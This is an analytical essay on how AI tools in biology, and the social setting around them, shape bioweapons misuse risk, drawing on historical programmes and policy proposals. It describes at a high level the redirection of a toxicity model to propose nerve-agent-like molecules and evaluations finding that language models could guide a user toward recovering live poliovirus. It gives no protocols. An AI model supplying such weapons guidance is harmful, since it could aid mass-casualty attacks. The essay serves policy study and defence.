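# How the social setting of AI tools in biology shapes the risk of misuse

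## AI tools in biology and what their social setting includes

Biologists now use artificial intelligence (AI) to answer laboratory questions, design proteins and plan experiments. Most of them want to develop medicines or vaccines, or simply to gain knowledge. Some of the same AI abilities could help someone make a biological weapon, meaning a germ or toxin prepared for deliberate harm. Biologists faced this problem long before AI, and they use the term "dual-use research" for research whose results could serve both beneficial and harmful ends.

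Biosecurity and biosafety are easy to confuse. Biosecurity means measures against deliberate misuse of biology, such as checking who is ordering DNA. Biosafety means measures against accidents and unintended exposure in biological work, such as a ventilated cabinet that keeps a sample out of a technician's lungs.

The danger AI adds is hard to judge from the software alone. In their review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) tie the risk to who uses a system, what they know and intend, what laboratory tools and materials they can get, and which safeguards are in place. Sociotechnical analysis is the study of a technology together with the people, organisations and rules through which it works. Researchers were studying biological weapons this way long before AI became a concern.

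### The tools

A large language model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is an AI system that is trained mainly on text and can answer questions and carry out tasks in ordinary language. *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, by the biosecurity group SecureBio, describes how an OpenAI model performed on biology tasks with the company's biological content filters switched off. The model went to a limited set of organisations in June 2026. On three of four knowledge tests, it beat every model SecureBio had tested before. It also did well at longer jobs, such as reproducing published biological AI tools.

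Five months later, on 24 November 2026, came OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*. GPT-6 models are general-purpose, yet they designed protein structures and sequences by reasoning and writing code, with some help from specialised models in supplying sequences and choosing candidates. Laboratory tests found evidence of binding across five targets. (A protein binds when it sticks to a chosen molecule, which is how many drugs work.)

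Protein design used to be a task for biological AI models, which are trained on biological data, such as protein or DNA sequences, to predict or design biological molecules. AlphaFold, the best known, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence. Evo 2 was trained on about nine trillion DNA base pairs. Chan and colleagues describe how researchers used Evo 2 and its predecessor to write complete genomes for a small virus that infects bacteria; 16 of the resulting viruses worked in the laboratory. Because these models take in sequences, structures or functions, and not requests that they could refuse as a chatbot might, their safeguards have to be mostly outside the model.

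An AI agent is a language model that carries out many-step tasks on its own, using other software. An agent connected to a laboratory where robots do the pipetting can run experiments as well as suggest them. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes such a link with the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. The aim was to make a protein cheaply in a mixture of cell machinery, without living cells. GPT-5 designed a batch of experiments, a program checked that the robots could physically carry them out, the robots ran them, and the data went back to GPT-5 for the next batch. Over six rounds, the system tried more than 36,000 mixtures and cut the cost of the protein by 40% compared with the best earlier method. GPT-5's part of each cycle took about an hour, according to Scientific American. The work covered only one protein and one reaction system, and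 people still had to oversee the reagents and the changes to the protocol.

The boundaries between these tools are becoming less clear. In August 2026 Anthropic published results for 1,320 protein designs that its language model Claude produced by running specialist biological models. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports that the designs succeeded against 14 of 15 targets and that two outside firms made and tested the proteins. Users who could not operate the specialist software themselves can now ask for its output in plain language.

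### The setting

The social setting of AI tools in biology includes, first, their users and those users' motives. A novice in this field is a person with little or no laboratory experience. Uplift is how much better people do at a task with an AI system than with other available resources, such as an internet search, and it varies with the user. Chan and colleagues expect lone actors to gain mainly information and troubleshooting, while organised groups can pool the skills needed to put the same information into practice. Insiders are a separate worry because they already hold the credentials that a check would require. States gain least in relative terms because they start from a high level, though a small gain for a large state programme could matter more than a large gain for an amateur.

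The social setting of AI tools in biology includes the habits of the laboratories that use them. Much of biology depends on tacit knowledge, the skill and know-how that people gain by practice or hold as a team and that written instructions do not fully convey. Laboratories also differ in how readily people speak up. International guidance asks a lot of workplace norms. *Unmet Expectations*, a 2025 survey of life scientists at a major research institution, notes that this guidance expects scientists to follow the rules when nobody is watching and to act on a risk even where no rule exists yet.

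Funders can attach conditions to their money, such as requiring synthesis screening, in which makers of synthetic DNA and RNA check what is ordered and who orders it. Under a White House policy of 5 November 2026, anyone who takes US federal money for life sciences must buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers that do this screening.

Companies decide who gets a model and in what form. They can release it with open weights, which means publishing the model's trained parameters so that anyone can download, run and alter it. They can also offer vetted access, which they often call trusted access, and give a model or capability only to users whose identity and purpose have been checked. A developer can end a vetted user's access by closing the account, but an open release is hard to reverse because people keep the copies they have downloaded.

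Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), a briefing for US lawmakers, finds that the United States has no single overarching federal law on biosafety and biosecurity. Enforceable penalties come from the Federal Select Agent Program, which covers only certain agents and toxins. A July 2026 White House policy on high-risk research covers experiments that would turn a computer design into a dangerous altered pathogen, but it covers purely computational work only if a country or other entity of concern is involved. The November screening policy places duties on DNA suppliers and their customers, but not necessarily on AI developers.

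The oldest rules come from relations between states. Lalitha Sundaram, a researcher at Cambridge, points out that the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention and the Chemical Weapons Convention ban purposes rather than particular technologies. A state that develops a biological weapon breaks the biological weapons treaty whether or not it used AI.

### A chain of four probabilities

A simple formula puts the tools and the setting into one picture. For misuse to happen, someone must intend it, get access to the tool and materials, succeed in making something harmful, and escape being stopped:

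P(misuse) = P(intent) × P(access, given intent) × P(success, given intent and access) × P(not stopped, given all three)

Each probability applies only to cases that passed the earlier steps. The second factor, for instance, is the chance that someone who intends harm gets access, which may be quite different from an ordinary user's chance.

Different institutions influence each link. Treaties, professional norms and the politics that make a weapon look useful or shameful all affect intent. Sundaram raises the possibility that AI could also affect intent, by spreading stories that make biological weapons seem necessary. Access depends on AI companies, DNA makers, funders and the authorities that license work with dangerous agents. Success depends on training, equipment and colleagues, so universities, employers and firms that rent out robotic laboratories matter here. Stopping an attempt depends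 on co-workers who notice something, companies that monitor accounts, and police and intelligence services.

The table shows how the links interact. **All its numbers are invented** and carry no information about the real risk.

| Invented case | Intent | Access | Success | Not stopped | Misuse, per billion users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older tool | 1 in 100,000 | 0.5 | 0.002 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Stronger tool, nothing else changed | 1 in 100,000 | 0.5 | 0.006 | 0.5 | 15 |
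| Stronger tool, vetted access | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 | 0.006 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Stronger tool, open weights | 1 in 100,000 | 0.9 | 0.006 | 0.6 | about 32 |

The stronger tool is equally capable in the last three rows. It triples the chance of success and does not change intent. The total varies more than tenfold across those rows because the developer's choice about release changes how many people with bad intent get the tool and whether anyone could notice them.

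The row for vetted access overstates the benefit of vetting, because people whom the company turns away can go back to the older tool. If 0.4 of those with harmful intent do that, they add 4 cases per billion, and the total becomes 7. Vetting still halves the risk from the stronger tool in this example, but it no longer brings the risk below where it started. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) builds a more technical chain of this kind and shows that when several routes lead past a barrier, a single small number for that barrier understates the chance of getting through. The paper also estimates each step separately for different types of actor, because a team skilled enough to clear one laboratory step is more likely to clear the next. It separates probability from harm by defining risk as the number of attempts in a year, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the expected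 casualties. Vaccines and disease surveillance mostly reduce the expected casualties.

So no single chain covers all of "AI and biology". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that each combination of user and tool needs its own assessment, since a safeguard that works in one case may do little in another. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), which applies a framework from Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI, divides the problem similarly, into what models can do, who might misuse them and under what conditions.

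### What limits the risk now

Analysts who accept the whole chain can still disagree about which link limits misuse. Some think AI capability now drives the risk because it makes success easier and weakens a main check on access. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) cites controlled trials in which people with modest scientific backgrounds wrote significantly stronger plans for acquiring a biological weapon when they had a leading AI model. It adds that AI protein design has weakened synthesis screening, which the United States has relied on for more than twenty years.

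Trials at the laboratory bench have so far found much smaller gains than trials at the computer, and the other camp bases its case on that gap. The fullest short statement of that case is *Apathy and hyperbole cloud the real risks of AI bioweapons*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 2024. The article argues that living organisms change and react to how people handle them, so a would-be weapon maker faces a long stretch of trial and error. It considers the skill to handle a pathogen throughout that process a greater barrier than getting hold of the pathogen. It also argues that more states and terrorist groups would have managed the work if it were simple.

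This camp can also point to earlier alarms. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*, a social-science paper from 2014, collected predictions that new tools would soon let amateurs engineer organisms at home, including one from 2003 that the home molecular laboratory was "not far off". The paper described the resulting fear of garage bioterrorism as a myth.

Parts of the sceptical case are out of date. The Bulletin article relied on a 2023 British intelligence assessment that rated AI as equal to an extremely junior analyst, which no longer fits the models of late 2026. The argument from history is also weaker than it looks. Biological attacks may have been rare because few people wanted to carry them out or because few had the skill. If the reason was lack of skill, and AI supplies some of it, the historical record is a poor guide to the future. The argument about handling living things seems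 to hold up better, since that work depends more on manual skill and equipment than on advice. But *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* warns that laboratory automation and automated DNA synthesis may turn some physical barriers into informational ones, which AI can help people overcome.

Two large expert assessments come down between the camps. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), by a committee of the US body that advises the government on science, looked at biological AI models and asked what they add in three harmful uses. Its findings, from March 2025, were:

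- **Designing toxins and other simple molecules:** existing tools could do it, but the harm would probably stay local.
- **Making an existing pathogen more harmful:** tools might model a few specific features, but data were too scarce and the biology too tangled for much more.
- **Designing a new virus from scratch:** no tool could do it, and the committee knew of no dataset that could train one.

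The National Academies committee added that designing something with AI does not necessarily make it easier to produce. It recommended an "if-then" strategy, in which agencies watch for new datasets, because data come before capability, and reassess the risk when a given kind of dataset appears. It also found a distinct lack of empirical studies on the biosecurity risks of these tools.

The finding on viruses needed qualifying within about a year, after the work on viruses that infect bacteria. How much of it still holds is debatable. Chan and colleagues cite a later analysis that found that the viable Evo 2 genomes were close to known sequences. As of September 2026, they knew of no published study in which AI had designed a new human pathogen that worked in the laboratory.

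The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026), which had advisers from more than 30 countries, gave more attention to language models. It found that they can supply detailed information relevant to weapons, troubleshoot procedures and provide some tacit knowledge. One model outperformed 94% of specialists on a virology troubleshooting test. In 2025, several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices. But Bengio and colleagues were substantially uncertain how this affects the actual risk, because making a weapon still requires equipment, regulated materials and difficult procedures.

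Some of that uncertainty will take a long time to resolve. A realistic trial of weapons work could itself break the law or a treaty, so researchers test harmless substitutes, and governments classify much of the remaining evidence. Bengio and colleagues could not tell whether existing evaluations overstate or understate the danger. They also left open whether AI mostly speeds up people who already have the skills or makes it feasible for novices to develop a weapon.

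## The drug-discovery team that had not considered misuse

Spiez Convergence is a Swiss conference series that began in 2014. Scientists, companies and officials meet there to discuss how new research could affect the treaties against chemical and biological weapons. For the 2021 meeting, the organisers invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a US company that uses AI to look for new medicines, to talk about how someone could misuse such AI. The company had spent years building models that predict toxicity to help drug developers avoid harmful molecules. To prepare the talk, the team used a model to look for toxic molecules instead.

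In under six hours, the team's model proposed 40,000 molecules. One was VX, a nerve agent that can kill a person with a few salt-sized grains, and the model rated many new molecules as more toxic than known chemical weapons. The team published the result in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in March 2022 as a warning to others in the field, and withheld the operational detail. "The thought had never previously struck us," the team wrote of misuse, in a passage quoted in *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022), an announcement from King's College London, one co-author's university.

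### What a predicted molecule leaves unproved

Nobody made any of the molecules, so it is unknown whether a chemist could make the new ones or whether they would be as toxic as the model predicted. A model of this kind learns from chemicals that people have already tested, so its scores for unfamiliar ones are extrapolations. VX appeared in the results, which is some evidence that the search was moving toward toxic molecules, but much weaker evidence that the model was right about the new ones.

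*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* (2026), a review of computational drug design, describes the finding fairly accurately: the exercise showed how easily a team can redirect such a model, but did not test whether the particular structures were toxic. Other accounts are less precise. The King's announcement calls the molecules "highly toxic", although the model only predicted this and nobody tested it.

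The conference's organisers were fairly calm about the result. Brackmann, Gemünden and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective*, accept that it is a wake-up call but point out that traditional chemical weapons would be easier to produce than new ones. The drug-discovery paper expresses more concern about the step from design to substance, citing the few checks on companies that make chemicals to order. Its co-author Filippa Lentzos of King's later co-wrote the sceptical Bulletin article on AI and biological weapons. The two positions are compatible, because a design tool can be easy to redirect even if a weapon is still hard to make.

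The case is also about chemistry. A nerve agent is not alive, so the sceptics' point about the difficulty of handling living things does not apply to it.

### Why nobody had asked

The team had worked on neurotoxins and Ebola, but their training had not covered misuse, and machine-learning research did not require anyone to think about it. Scientists also get little reward for considering misuse, since the usual measures of research productivity don't count attention to social consequences.

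The lack of attention to misuse extended beyond this one company. *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research* (2018) describes a Swiss project with participants from more than 30 academic life-science institutes, only one of which reportedly had specific guidelines for responsible behaviour. Most participants thought the risk of misuse was very low compared with other criminal or terrorist threats. They also stressed that their laboratories followed strict biosafety rules, which also cover much of biosecurity. That is a reasonable answer from a laboratory that stores biological materials, but biosafety rules do not help a team whose product is software.

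For the company, the invitation was luck, but the organisers deliberately choose speakers whose research could affect the treaties. They find that many speakers start thinking about misuse before they arrive. This arrangement was rather fragile. Brackmann and colleagues explain that the biological weapons treaty had no effective process for reviewing new science in 2022, so the work fell to whichever governments chose to do it. Switzerland was one that did, holding a conference every two years.

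The team proposed ways to make preventing misuse depend less on luck. They called for discussion at major scientific conferences, impact statements in grant applications, a hotline to the authorities, and early ethics training for computing students. They also suggested that developers offer models through a controlled interface and release code and data only on request.

### Evans's argument

In *When All Research Is Dual Use* (2022), Sam Weiss Evans treats the case as a symptom of a larger problem than a lack of training. Evans, who studies how societies govern science, wrote the essay for the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), which the US Congress had just created and which was about to start work. He thinks policymakers still believe a myth that science serves society best when society leaves it alone. He sees science as a social system, so whether anyone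 asks if an AI tool could do harm depends on institutional culture, economics, politics and ethics as much as on the science.

This is why Evans objects to lists. After the anthrax attacks of 2001, the US government wrote special rules for certain pathogens and for findings that someone could directly misapply. Overseers put most of their resources into research they already knew might be worrying and had barely any left for the rest. So new dangers, he argues, are most likely to appear in the areas that get the least security attention. The toxicity model is a fairly good example, because a list of pathogens would not have covered software meant to make drugs safer.

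Evans took the point further in *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026), a briefing paper for the Federation of American Scientists, a US policy organisation. A researcher who is not using a listed pathogen may be wrongly reassured by the list and conclude that security is somebody else's problem. Evans calls the general pattern the "streetlight effect", after the habit of searching where the light is good. An agency that works through export controls, for example, will tend to overlook dangers those controls cannot reach.

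The team had good intentions but still did not consider misuse. Brackmann and colleagues similarly found when running the conferences that a lack of awareness was often a bigger problem than bad intent. Impact Ethics' *When Intent Isn't Enough* (2026) adds that risks also arise later, as research circulates and other people repurpose it.

The case supports Evans's claim that lists miss things, since one overlooked model is enough to show this. But his conclusion that *all* research is inherently dual use goes further than the case does, because one model cannot show that every project has a harmful use worth an overseer's time.

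### The remedies

Evans would start by broadening who takes part in peer review. Funding agencies could add social scientists, practitioners from outside universities and, where relevant, security specialists to the panels that judge grant proposals. The Joint Genome Institute, part of the US Department of Energy, already included security, ethics and legal experts in its reviews, and some journals were trying security reviews of manuscripts. He admits that this comes close to interfering with researchers' autonomy.

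Funders could also ask for more work on security. The National Science Foundation already judges proposals partly on their "broader impacts", and Evans would have that criterion explicitly cover security work throughout a project. His other model is the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, a military research funder, whose programme managers form advisory groups on legal, ethical and dual-use questions while they are designing a programme. According to Evans, these groups have changed the calls for proposals and the research that followed. Funding conditions do not, however, bind people who work without the funder's money.

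Evans's example for students is the International Genetically Engineered Machine (iGEM) competition, where about 6,000 synthetic biology students each year learn to consider a project's social context while designing it. He wants this kind of training from high school onwards. iGEM alone would probably not have reached the people who built the toxicity model, because its students engineer organisms, so the paper's emphasis on computing students is a useful addition.

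The most distinctive proposal is to treat governance as a set of experiments. An agency would try a rule on a small scale, record what it expected to happen, and publish the results, including the failures. Evans would test old rules the same way. A 1985 presidential directive exempts fundamental research from security oversight unless the government classifies it, and he asks whether that Cold War policy still works.

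There is not much evidence that these remedies work. The essay names places that have tried them but reports no case in which a broader panel or a trained student caught a danger that everyone else had missed. Evans's own approach would require someone to check whether the remedies work.

### Setting priorities when everything counts

*Google “Toaster Laser” (2025)* is a set of letters about export controls in Issues in Science and Technology. The letters answer a different author, but one raises an obvious objection that also applies here. A law lecturer at Southern Cross University in Australia observes that even a toaster can have a military application, and asks how anyone can regulate if all research and technology are dual use. The lecturer would drop the term "dual use" and have people specify who is at risk, from what, and how the harm would happen.

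A hypothetical example shows how serious the objection is. Suppose a country has 100,000 research projects. A list covers 1,000 of them, of which 40 are dangerous, and 10 of the other 99,000 are dangerous too. A reviewer who picks projects at random will find, on average, one dangerous project in every 25 listed ones and one in every 9,900 unlisted ones. Even if 400 of the unlisted projects were dangerous, ten times as many as on the list, she would have to read about 250 to find one. So even if Evans is right that most of the danger lies outside the list, she would still find dangerous projects faster by reading listed ones.

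Lists are also easier to obey and enforce than vague duties, because a laboratory can tell whether a list applies to it, an inspector can check, and a court can impose a penalty. In another of the letters, a researcher at Lund University in Sweden warns that ambiguous rules may lead scientists to censor themselves or avoid sensitive but important subjects, and that security measures are difficult to reverse. The researcher prefers targeted measures based on evidence of a threat.

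Evans does not want to abolish lists, which he says will have "very limited, though still essential, utility". He also says he is not asking for more regulations and reporting. I think the most defensible reading of his proposal is that everyone would answer a quick question and very few would need a full review.

 For Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, the cheap question cost one talk and less than a day of computing.

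If thousands of teams work out how their research could do harm, somebody has to decide which reports matter. The essay proposes better forums for debate but no method for choosing. Many of the alarms will be false. Brackmann and colleagues recall early fears that 3D printing would let weapon makers get round export controls, which had not come true by 2022. They found it useful to revisit old topics and downgrade some.

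The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemicals based on their intended purpose, so it covers even a molecule that an AI system has just invented. The treaty's verification measures are narrower and rely on three schedules of named chemicals.

### What the commission recommended

By the time NSCEB reported in April 2025, Evans had joined its staff and led its work on biosecurity, according to NC State's notice for a university talk, *Sam Weiss Evans on Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026). So where the commission agrees with his essay, its agreement is not independent support.

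NSCEB's chapter *Protect Against the Harms of Biotechnology* says that lists of organisms and experiments work best when researchers already know how concerned to be about each one, and less well for new or poorly understood risks. Lists also go out of date, and the government took 10 years to modernise its oversight of worrying dual-use research. The commission found that many of the responsible agencies regard biosecurity as peripheral to their main job, and that the government does not routinely evaluate whether its biosecurity tools work.

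Its main proposal was that Congress could create a single body for biosecurity and biosafety, probably inside the Department of Commerce. Several of the body's tasks resemble what Evans had asked for:

- It would look for emerging risks, partly through a no-fault reporting system in which companies and universities could raise concerns.
- It would pay for new safety tools, and for methods that biosafety officers could use on projects that existing policies do not fit.
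- It would test new tools and ways of organising oversight in a "sandbox", a controlled trial with the people they affect.

The body would also license high-containment laboratories and take over and modernise the Federal Select Agent Program, the main US list. The chapter does not adopt the claim that all research is dual use. Mainly the experimental side of the essay survived.

The choice of the Commerce Department is open to challenge. The commission liked the department's culture of promoting innovation, but *Envisioning an Independent Bioresponsibility Authority* (2025), from Texas A&M's Bush School, would disqualify the department for nearly the same reason. It says an independent agency must be separate from any department that funds, conducts or promotes life-science research. NTI (2025), a non-profit security organisation, supports a new agency and wants it to build biosecurity into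 research and funding from the start. A body that promotes an industry may regulate it too leniently, but one with no ties to researchers may hear about problems later, and the no-fault reporting system would depend on researchers' trust.

Congress has taken up only part of this. The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced on 29 January 2026, would make synthesis screening compulsory for DNA makers and, according to the National Law Review, would set up a governance sandbox at the National Institute of Standards and Technology. It would also give the White House 90 days to assess biosecurity oversight. Evans supports the bill but told an audience at CSPO, a science policy centre at Arizona State University, that DNA screening is "just a fleck of pepper" on a growing pizza of biological threats. As of September 2026, the new agency existed only in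 draft legislation.

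## Soviet anthrax production and the dispute over hands-on knowledge

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals stopped at a list of molecules, so its exercise could not show how hard the remaining steps would be. Some of the best evidence on that comes from the Soviet Union, which ran a large biological weapons programme until the early 1990s. Soviet scientists designed an anthrax weapon at an institute in Russia and sent it to a plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, for production.

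The staff at Stepnogorsk received about 400 pages of documents and a sample of the agent. After two years they still could not make the weapon, so they asked its designers to work alongside them. Even with their help, it took three more years. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biological weapons programmes at George Mason University in Virginia, told this story on the Hear This Idea podcast, in the episode *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*. She used it again in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* (2026), her reply to the fear that AI will make such weapons easy to develop.

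The visitors filled gaps in the documents. The staff spent most of the remaining time adapting the process to Stepnogorsk, where the equipment, personnel and local conditions were different. Even the acidity of the water can affect biological work. The staff had to find out by experiment what to change, and the weapon they produced differed from the one designed in Russia. According to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a second facility had the same trouble when it tried to produce the Soviet smallpox weapon from documents and a sample.

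Excellent civilian scientists also needed years to learn weapons work. Vector, a Soviet virus institute founded in the 1970s, recruited leading virologists from Novosibirsk and had a famous smallpox expert as its director. Its staff spent about five years learning, with help from scientists at an older weapons facility. The US programme drew on universities such as Harvard and MIT but had nobody to learn weapons work from. Its veterans told Ben Ouagrham-Gormley that it took them about two decades to feel they knew their agents well enough.

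She gathered these accounts in an oral history project with Kathleen Vogel, another scholar of biological weapons. They interviewed former US and Soviet scientists, technicians and managers. Few people have ever done this work, so the interviews are hard to replace. But they rely on memory, and each veteran set their own standard for knowing "enough". A military plant also has to produce a reliable weapon in quantity, while a small group could settle for much less, and Stepnogorsk did eventually succeed. I would read the case fairly narrowly, as showing that a trained staff with full documents still needed the designers' help and then years of trial and error.

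### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult, had no designers to consult. It is best known for releasing the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, but it had tried biological weapons first. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa'ida's Anthrax Program*, a 2009 article by René Pita and Rohan Gunaratna, notes that the cult had plenty of money and equipment. As a religious organisation, it also had tax exemptions and some legal protection from state interference. In the summer of 1993, members sprayed anthrax bacteria from a building in Tokyo, but they used a harmless strain that vaccine makers use, and the preparation was also poor.

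The cult's lead biologist, Seiichi Endo, had a doctorate in virology, but the cult worked on anthrax, a bacterium, and botulinum toxin, which a bacterium produces. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley told Hear This Idea that skill with one agent helps surprisingly little with another, so a group that fails and switches agents is more or less starting again.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also blames secrecy. A hidden programme has to pick people for their loyalty, limit what each person knows and keep teams apart. This makes the programme harder to detect but also harder to run, because a scientist who is stuck may not know that a colleague has solved the problem. Her clearest examples come from states. Iraq replaced competent scientists with loyal ones, and South Africa put a dentist in charge of one of its facilities. In *Barriers to bioweapons* (2012), she finds that the same organisational limits held back Aum.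 Her 2026 article adds that the threat of an inspection or a police raid can be enough to make a programme stop work, move its equipment or destroy its stocks, which is especially damaging when the stocks are alive.

Bad management cannot be the whole explanation, because the same cult, with the same leaders and the same need for secrecy, did make sarin. Perhaps its chemists were better than its biologists, or perhaps living agents are harder to work with. The podcast's interviewer also worried that, because cults and dictatorships tend to be badly run, the next group might simply have a better manager. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley answered that secrecy forces even competent scientists to put loyalty first. That seems right for a large programme, but a handful of people who already trust each other would have less of this problem.

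### Know-how in people, teams and organisations

More broadly, the 2026 article criticises threat assessments for treating access to instructions as if it were skill. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks analysts also define tacit knowledge too narrowly, as laboratory tips that somebody could write down. Some of it does consist of such tips, but a person's skill can also be partly unconscious, and then it passes to others only through long work side by side. A team has knowledge that no single member fully holds, and it tends to disappear when the team breaks up. An organisation's habits and how it divides work also affect whether experiments succeed.

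After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States paid former weapons scientists to stay at their old institutes so that they would not go to Iran or North Korea. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thought this sensible at first. She later concluded that it could backfire at institutes where the important knowledge belonged to a team, because the money kept the team together and working on the same agents.

Vogel's study of a civilian experiment, which Ben Ouagrham-Gormley described to Hear This Idea, also illustrates the role of hands-on knowledge. In 2002, scientists in New York announced that they had synthesised poliovirus, and many people took this to mean that anyone could build a virus from public information and mail-order materials. Vogel found that the work depended on one low-tech preparation step. Students learn it in class, but some people in the laboratory were much better at it than others.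 A Belgian researcher spent about a year there learning to do it and succeeded, but could not repeat it back home, and the scientists suspected that the water was the reason.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's other main complaint is that assessments cover only the first stage of a programme, which is whether AI could help a lone actor design an agent. To use the agent as a weapon, somebody would still have to produce it in quantity, keep it stable, test it and spread it. Each stage needs different skills and is another point at which the agent can fail. Both the US and Soviet programmes had contamination problems that they sometimes could not solve.

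This criticism is only partly fair. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, quoted in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, agrees that researchers understand the operational side of weapons development less well than the laboratory side. But *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* extends its estimates to casualties, and GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* traces the risk from intent to deaths. The GovAI report lists both Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Roger Brent, one of her main opponents in this debate, among the people who helped with it.

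She bases her policy advice on what she thinks makes biological weapons hard to produce. Export controls force a secret programme to buy from whichever suppliers it can find, and the parts may not work together. Inspections under the biological weapons treaty would disrupt a programme even if they never caught anyone. She would not start by regulating AI, and she wants evidence from scientists who use it in real experiments before anyone writes rules.

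### "Each new technology removes the need for skill"

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley calls the opposing view the "de-skilling" narrative. She traces it to US intelligence statements in the mid-1980s that a biological weapon needs only material, equipment and scientific information. Since then, people have said that DNA synthesis, synthetic biology, the gene-editing tool CRISPR and now AI would each let untrained people make such weapons.

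She offers a few reasons why the idea has lasted. One is that analysts borrowed their thinking from nuclear weapons, where the material is scarce and governments guard it. Because biological equipment is sold openly, they concluded that biological weapons must be easy to make. Another is that the US and Soviet programmes ended decades ago, which leaves few people with the authority to correct the record. Even veterans of those programmes get it wrong at first. When she asked a former Soviet scientist whether terrorists could make an anthrax weapon, he said of course they could. She asked him to go through it stage by stage, and by the end he had changed his mind. Former US weapons scientists reacted similarly.

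*Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*, the 2014 paper by Catherine Jefferson, Filippa Lentzos and Claire Marris that called garage bioterrorism a myth, criticised the narrative from another direction. It argued that people in the policy debate treated synthetic biologists' goal of making biology easier to engineer as if they had already achieved it. It also distinguished between claims that warnings tend to combine: that a new field needs less skill, that cheap DNA gives terrorists dangerous agents, that amateurs could design new ones, and that terrorists want to carry out biological attacks with mass casualties.

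For her book *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?*, Vogel talked to the scientists behind several experiments that caused alarm in the early 2000s. She found that results which seemed quick had drawn on decades of experience in particular laboratories. Her more recent *AI and bio threat assessments* applies the point to governments that want to use AI to detect weapons programmes. AI systems work with data already recorded in a usable form, so she thinks they are no use for judging the tacit side of weapons work. She also considers them poor at working out intent.

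These critics are not fully independent of one another. Vogel and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley share a set of interviews, and Lentzos co-wrote the sceptical Bulletin article on AI. Still, the historical record so far mostly supports them. Peter Bergen, in CTC Sentinel's *Terrorists and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2026), finds that terrorists after 2001 only experimented with crude weapons of low lethality, despite politicians' fears.

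It is less clear how far that record applies to AI. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that new tools create new problems, which the user needs expertise to notice and fix. This was a good argument about laboratory kits and DNA machines, which do one job and cannot explain what went wrong. A language model can at least offer a possible explanation, so applying the argument to AI requires further evidence.

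### The case that AI can supply what is missing

Brent and McKelvey (2025) make the most direct attack on the tacit-knowledge argument in *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk*. RAND, a US research institute, published the final version that December. Brent and McKelvey think existing safety assessments underestimate the risk because the assessments assume that making a biological weapon requires tacit knowledge and rely on tests that miss how AI could help both beginners and people who already have skills.

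Brent and McKelvey's main historical case is Anders Breivik, the Norwegian far-right terrorist who built a bomb in 2011. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a summary from the University of Virginia, describes how Breivik taught himself difficult chemistry from the internet, without scientific training or a teacher. Instructions alone were not enough for him either, because he had to choose between methods, work around practical problems and recover from failures. He also kept notes meant to teach others. They assert that his work was easily more complex than the laboratory manipulations people use with animal viruses.

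Brent and McKelvey use cases like this to draw up a list of "elements of success", such as getting materials and carrying out technical procedures, and ask whether a language model can put each one into words. They tested three models from 2024, Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and concluded that all three could accurately guide a user through recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA. Since the guidance could extend to other agents, they expect AI to increase the number of people who can do complicated biological work. They want better tests and stronger safeguards, including limits on who can use the most powerful models, but warn that it may already be too late for better tests to make much difference.

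McKelvey has put the conclusion more strongly in an article he co-wrote with RAND's president. In a passage quoted in Hiebert's *AI Is Reviving Fears Around Bioterrorism. What's the Real Risk?*, they wrote that "thanks to relentless technological advances," the barriers "are falling apart." Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says she has been hearing a similar claim since the 1980s.

I find the Breivik case useful but not decisive. It shows that one determined amateur can complete a long technical project without a teacher or a team, contrary to the view that this is impossible. But it is a single case, chosen because it succeeded, and we would need to know how many people tried something similar and failed. It also involved chemistry rather than biology, and Aum succeeded at chemistry too.

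The poliovirus result is more interesting because Vogel had used the same virus to argue the opposite, though possibly with a different laboratory method. Both could be right, since she looked at what people could do with their hands, while Brent and McKelvey looked at whether a model's guidance was accurate. A model might give the Belgian researcher perfect instructions, and perhaps even suggest checking the water, but he might still need months of lab work.

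Richard Moulange, who works on AI and biosecurity policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, bases his case on test scores. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he discusses the virology troubleshooting test on which a model beat most specialists. Many of its questions include an image, such as a photograph of a dish, and ask what went wrong in the experiment. Virologists scored about 22% on questions from their own areas of expertise, the best teams of experts scored about 40%, and an OpenAI model scored roughly 45% in early 2025.

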